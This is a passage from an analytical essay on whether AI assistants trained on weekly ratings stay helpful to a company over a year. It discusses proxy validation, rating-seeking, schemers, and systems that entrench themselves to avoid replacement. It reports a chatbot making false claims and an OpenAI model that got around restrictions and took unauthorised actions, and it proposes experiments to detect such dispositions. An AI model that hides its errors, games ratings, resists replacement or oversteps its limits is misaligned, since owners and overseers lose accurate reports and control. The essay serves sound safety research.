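|---|---|---|
| Struggling companies | 40 of 100 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Healthy companies | 18 of 20 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| All companies | 58 of 120 (48%) | 86 of 120 (72%) |

Among both struggling and healthy companies, those that closed a branch were more likely to survive than those that didn't. Overall, they were less likely to survive, because most of them were already struggling. A model trained only on the totals could forecast survival accurately and still wrongly advise a company against closing a branch. The model could compare similar companies if the records described their condition well, but records rarely include an owner's private worries about next year's orders.

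Statistical corrections do not reliably solve this problem. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on how much advertising listeners would tolerate on Pandora, an internet radio service. Researchers compared its results with estimates made from ordinary records by several standard methods of adjusting for differences between listeners. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. The same problem affects the surrogate index when a hidden cause influences both the early measurement and the final result. For example, people with more free time are more active on a platform this week and more likely to still use it next year.

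Records also cover only what people did. Park and colleagues generated records of varied behaviour so that their robots could find the information they needed. No such collection exists for companies, and there are no past results for a contract that only an AI system would propose. Past records can still help to train a model that judges the assistant's plans, since much of good business judgement is knowing what usually happens. That model's judgements would be another proxy outcome.

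### Checking a proxy against real outcomes

A developer still has to check any of these substitutes against some real results. The experts at the workshop agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least a few long experiments, and they thought a few would be very valuable.

Checking a proxy takes far less long-horizon feedback than training on real outcomes. In the earlier example, detecting a 1% difference in profit between two versions of the assistant took about 800 company-years per version. A developer could give the old version to 800 companies and the new one to another 800, then compare the difference in profit after a year with the difference the proxy predicted. At the earlier illustrative prices, reviewing the companies and running the assistant would cost about $6 million. The developer could continue training on the proxy during that year.

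One such comparison tests the proxy for only one kind of change. Most of the workshop participants thought that an index works only for experiments similar to those used to build it, so an index based on notification changes could be very misleading about ranking changes. A platform also needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components to build it entirely from experiments, and few platforms have that many. The available experiments may also be unrepresentative, because companies usually stop the ones that are going badly.

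Training on a proxy can also weaken the correlation with the outcome that made it useful. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform where people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, more people will be active on day 7, but they may be no more likely to stay. Similarly, the shopping chatbot raised satisfaction by making false claims. In both cases the proxy may have been informative until somebody optimised it, so a check on earlier data would not have revealed the problem.

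The developer therefore has to repeat the check during training, using versions already trained heavily on the proxy. Results that take a year to arrive always describe an outdated version, so they can show whether the proxy was still reliable for that version, but not whether it remains reliable after later updates.

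## Whether helpfulness learned from one-week evaluations lasts a year

A developer that trains the company assistant on the owner's weekly ratings may well get an assistant that earns excellent ratings. Whether it still helps the company in November depends partly on its ability, such as whether it can keep track of a year's contracts and predict how customers will react to a discount. It also depends on its disposition, meaning what it tends to do with that ability. For example, an assistant might know that discounts lead customers to wait for the next one, but still offer one on Thursday because the owner rates it on Friday.

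A lack of ability usually shows up as mistakes. Disposition is harder to observe, because an assistant that aims to help the company and one that aims for a high rating at the end of the week behave the same way whenever the company's owner can tell good work from bad.

### What weekly ratings can distinguish

Of three equally able assistants, one might aim to make the company do well in the long run, another to carry out the owner's instructions, and the third to get a high rating at the end of each week.

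| Situation | Wants the company to do well | Follows instructions | Seeks the week's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks when an order will arrive | Checks and answers | Checks and answers | Checks and answers |
| In May, the assistant finds that a contract it negotiated in January will lose money | Tells the owner | Tells the owner if its instructions cover such errors | Keeps quiet if she is unlikely to notice this week |
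| A friendly client costs more than he brings in | Advises dropping him | Mentions it if asked to review clients | Recommends keeping him |
| The owner stops giving ratings in September | Carries on | Carries on | Hard to predict |

Most situations in a typical week resemble the first row, so the developer can't tell from the ratings which assistant it has. Situations like those in the second and third rows are rarer, and in those the ratings can favour the wrong assistant. With 10,000 copies, the developer collects 520,000 weekly ratings a year. If the owners' opinions conflict with their companies' long-run interests in 1% of weeks, 5,200 of those ratings reward the worse choice.

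Other motives are also consistent with the ratings. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that want to stay in use and would even give up reward for it. An assistant like that might keep the supplier records in a form that only it could follow, to make itself hard for the owner to replace. A "schemer" has a distant goal of its own and behaves well in training only for the chance to pursue it later. A model could also have a collection of narrower habits that together earn high ratings, rather than a single aim. Redwood Research argues that all of these can do about equally well in training, so which one emerges depends on other factors, such as whether training favours simple motives.

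### Reasons to expect helpfulness to last

Wanting to help the company may be the simplest pattern that fits the ratings. It applies equally to customer emails, contracts and hiring, and nothing in the ratings would teach the assistant to stop caring about the company when the week ends. To seek high ratings instead, the assistant would have to learn what each owner notices and overlooks. If training produces the simpler pattern, the assistant should be as disposed to help in week 50 as in week one.

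But simplicity is a weak argument when the ratings contain errors. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning easily picks up exceptions that help predict reward. A game-playing system can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. An assistant could learn to report its errors except when the owner wouldn't find them. Simplicity might decide between two motives that earn the same ratings, but rating-seeking has an advantage in those 5,200 weeks. Redwood Research also counts seeking reward as a simple goal, since it applies to every task.

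Pretraining provides a better reason for optimism. The text includes accountants who warn clients about next spring's tax bill and doctors who tell patients to stop smoking, so the ordinary concept of helping someone already extends well beyond a week. The ratings may only have to select that concept, which should take much less feedback than teaching it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related theory that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If that character is a conscientious adviser, it would already care how the user fares next year.

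Developers already rely on short training episodes to teach behaviour that matters over longer periods. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, gives the example of a model trained to refuse to help build a bomb. The training may use only short conversations, but the developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. Refusing out of habit, without any concern about the explosion, would be good enough here. Habit may not be enough in the company example, where the right decision in November depends on details that no habit covers.

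### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

The study by Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI provides the most direct evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the situations in which a model learned it. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. A language model then produced realistic conversations in 12 fields to test these traits, with criteria for grading the reply in each conversation. In one business case, for example, a good reply might avoid a commitment the user could not undo.

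The researchers trained one model on an ordinary mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. They trained a second with the same amount of computation, but replaced 5% of the mixture with the new conversations. They compared the models on 53 tests of honesty, safety, cheating and the quality of health advice. The second model, trained on the traits, did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three.

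In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 tests, including some unrelated to health. Its score on a test of whether models cheat at impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0% (higher means less cheating).

When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. It did not improve significantly on any of them when they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This is a bad sign for the company assistant, because an owner's weekly rating is probably closer to a reward for general helpfulness. A developer might get better results by grading each week's work against written criteria, such as whether the assistant admitted its errors and warned of later problems.

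Some of the gain came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

They also considered whether the model had merely learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real conversations with users, and the model improved on 14 of these, by an average of 3.6 points, so the whole effect is unlikely to depend on artificial-looking questions. The smaller gain may mean the benefit is smaller in ordinary use, although the tests differ in other ways too.

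"Persistently" in the study's title refers to resistance to pressure. A prompt to give bad medical advice lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to about 0.336. This is somewhat relevant to a year at a company, where customers and suppliers will often press the assistant to bend the rules, but it doesn't show what happens as months pass.

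OpenAI describes the transfer as extending across domains, tasks and grading setups. The training conversations were synthetic, so graders scored replies without waiting to see how any advice turned out, and the study did not vary the delay between an action and its result. If the training made the model more conscientious in general, that trait might well last the year. But honesty about medicine has a lot in common with honesty about code, whereas acting for a company's long-term good sometimes means doing what looks worse this week.

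### Why short feedback may not be enough

Carlsmith argues that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything beyond the episode, which he defines as the period in which consequences can affect the training update. If the owner gives her rating on Friday, the update depends only on what has happened by then. Two assistants that act identically until Friday get the same update, even if one cares about December and the other doesn't. If caring about December makes an assistant's results worse this week, for example because it doesn't offer a discount that would have brought in orders, training discourages it.

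The same is true of longer episodes. If a developer managed to train on year-long episodes, the training would directly encourage the assistant to consider effects within that year, but not after it. Carlsmith makes the same point using episodes of five minutes and a month, and notes that no training on Earth could penalise a model for ignoring the year five trillion.

Carlsmith allows that a model's goals could extend beyond the episode. He considers a developer that wants a model to pursue a company's profit over the next year. He thinks there isn't enough time to train the model on many year-long episodes, but the developer could reward short-term behaviour that seems likely to lead to long-term profit. The model might then come to care about the profit itself, or it might only learn to satisfy the developer's assessment. If the assessor is perceptive and hard to manipulate, a model that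 pursues long-term profit could earn the best reviews, because it doesn't spend time thinking about the assessor.

An imperfect assessor also can't reliably tell similar long-term goals apart. Carlsmith gives the example of a plan that looks good for the company over three years but might harm other people. A reward based on the actual results could reflect whether the plan did harm, but a reward based on a forecast often couldn't. The developer could therefore give the assistant a long-term goal that isn't the intended one.

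*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues, more pessimistically, that when rewards depend only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because nobody can penalise a lie that goes unnoticed. A model that lies only when nobody will notice is penalised no more than one that never lies, and its lies may earn it extra reward. More checks may just teach it which lies are risky. The essay compares this to a prisoner who has been caught several times trying to escape but would still leave if a riot left the front door open. The argument mainly concerns future systems that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning, so it is less convincing for an assistant whose behaviour comes mostly from pretraining. But a weekly rating has the same weakness whenever the assistant can predict what the owner will overlook.

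A developer could try to expose a bad disposition without waiting a year. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A model that cares only about its current reward has a reason to accept, even if the developers then decide not to release it, while a model with longer-term aims has a reason to decline. Cold Takes makes a similar point about a hypothetical model that could manipulate the people who train it. The model may do so if it values short-term reward, but may hold back if it values something later and expects to be found out. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore better evidence against rating-seeking than against scheming, and the evidence is weaker still if the model doesn't believe the offer.

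### Whether the shortage is partly protective

If training on short episodes doesn't teach a model to care about next year, it also doesn't reward plots that take a year to succeed. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah accepts that developers could easily make a model deceptive by accident. But he expects a model trained on week-long episodes to look for ways to get a high score after a week. He thinks a model would have a reason to seize power only if it had a much more ambitious goal, which he doesn't expect such training to produce by default. Even the "behaviorist" essay grants that the short-term feedback used today limits long-term power-seeking, although its author expects developers to give up some of that safety for more capable models.

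A system that cares only about immediate approval could still be useful over a long period. Carlsmith imagines a person asking such a system for a legal and ethical way to make a billion dollars by the end of next year. The system cares only whether she approves of each step it suggests. If she can recognise good steps, its best strategy is to suggest them, and following them may make her the money even though she could not have devised the plan herself. As with MONA, the results depend on how well she foresees each step's consequences.

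There are several replies to this protective view:

- Goals learned in short episodes may extend to longer ones anyway. Shah says that he knows of no argument that rules this out.
- The system may have a different idea of how long the episode is. Redwood Research points out that a reward-seeker might treat its whole deployment as a single episode, which would give it much more time to gain control over its reward.
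- Customers want long-term results, so developers have a commercial reason to train for them. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into one that pursues long-term goals, a worry that Carlsmith shares.

The protective view also conflicts with the hope that helpfulness will last, because it assumes that a model's goals extend about as far into the future as its feedback, and lasting helpfulness requires goals that extend much further. Both could be true only if training extends good aims further than bad ones. Pretraining might make this possible, since people ordinarily understand helping someone to include considering how that person will fare next year. But pretraining data also contains fictional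 AI systems that plot for decades. Shah thinks some of the scheming in current models is role-play of such characters. He also says that researchers would now rather remove writing about AI alignment from pretraining data, partly so that models are less likely to learn the character of a malicious AI.

### Failures that appeared only in extended use

OpenAI encountered a form of this problem in 2026, when staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI reported that its existing tests had missed some of the model's unwanted behavior. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, but the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it with new tests and a monitor that reviewed whole runs.

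None of the three imaginary assistants fits this behaviour well. OpenAI describes the model as taking unauthorised actions in pursuit of the user's goal, so it pushed too hard to finish the task and took too little care to stay within its limits. A company assistant with the same disposition might chase an unpaid invoice for months and eventually threaten the customer.

Some of the trouble came from a lack of ability. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour aligned for longer. If the company assistant offers a discount in August after being told in January not to, it may have lost track of the instruction, though the owner could easily mistake this for indifference.

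Longer use also gives rare failures more chances to happen. If an assistant has a 0.5% chance of a serious failure each day, the chance of seeing at least one is about 3% in a one-week test and about 84% in a year of use. This would be true even if the assistant's disposition never changed.

OpenAI's account doesn't give failure rates, and it covers runs of hours, days or weeks, so it can't show how an assistant would behave after a year. But it suggests a cheaper way to use long-horizon feedback. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. A developer could follow a few companies for a year and turn each late failure into a short exercise for the next version.

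### Testing at longer delays

Jagadeesh and colleagues changed the subject between training and testing. To find out whether helpfulness lasts, a developer could keep the subject the same and change how long it waits to judge results. It could train two copies of an assistant in simulated companies, one with feedback after a week and the other with feedback after a month, then test both copies' decisions by their results after a week, a month, three months and a year.

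The tests would need decisions in which the choice that looks best after a week turns out worse later, such as whether to offer a discount. To tell whether a poor choice comes from the model's disposition or its ability, the developer could ask the same model in another conversation which option would leave the company better off after a year. If it usually answers correctly but chooses the other option when doing the job, lack of knowledge probably isn't the cause.

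| Disposition | Trained on one-week feedback | Trained on one-month feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the company to do well | Chooses well at every delay | Chooses well at every delay |
| Follows instructions | Chooses well at long delays if told to consider the long run | The same |
| Seeks the rating | Chooses worse when results take more than a week | Chooses worse when results take more than a month |

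If moving the feedback from one week to one month also moved the drop in performance to one month, that would be the clearest sign of rating-seeking. The experiment could be small, since with 400 decisions at each delay, a fall from 90% good choices to 80% would be about four standard errors. The simulator can calculate the later results immediately, so the whole test might take only days.

A model that recognises the simulation as a test might behave differently in a real company. A scheming model might also choose well at every delay as long as it expected someone to check. The developer would therefore have to repeat part of the test in real companies, including some whose owners had stopped giving ratings, and wait the full year for the results.
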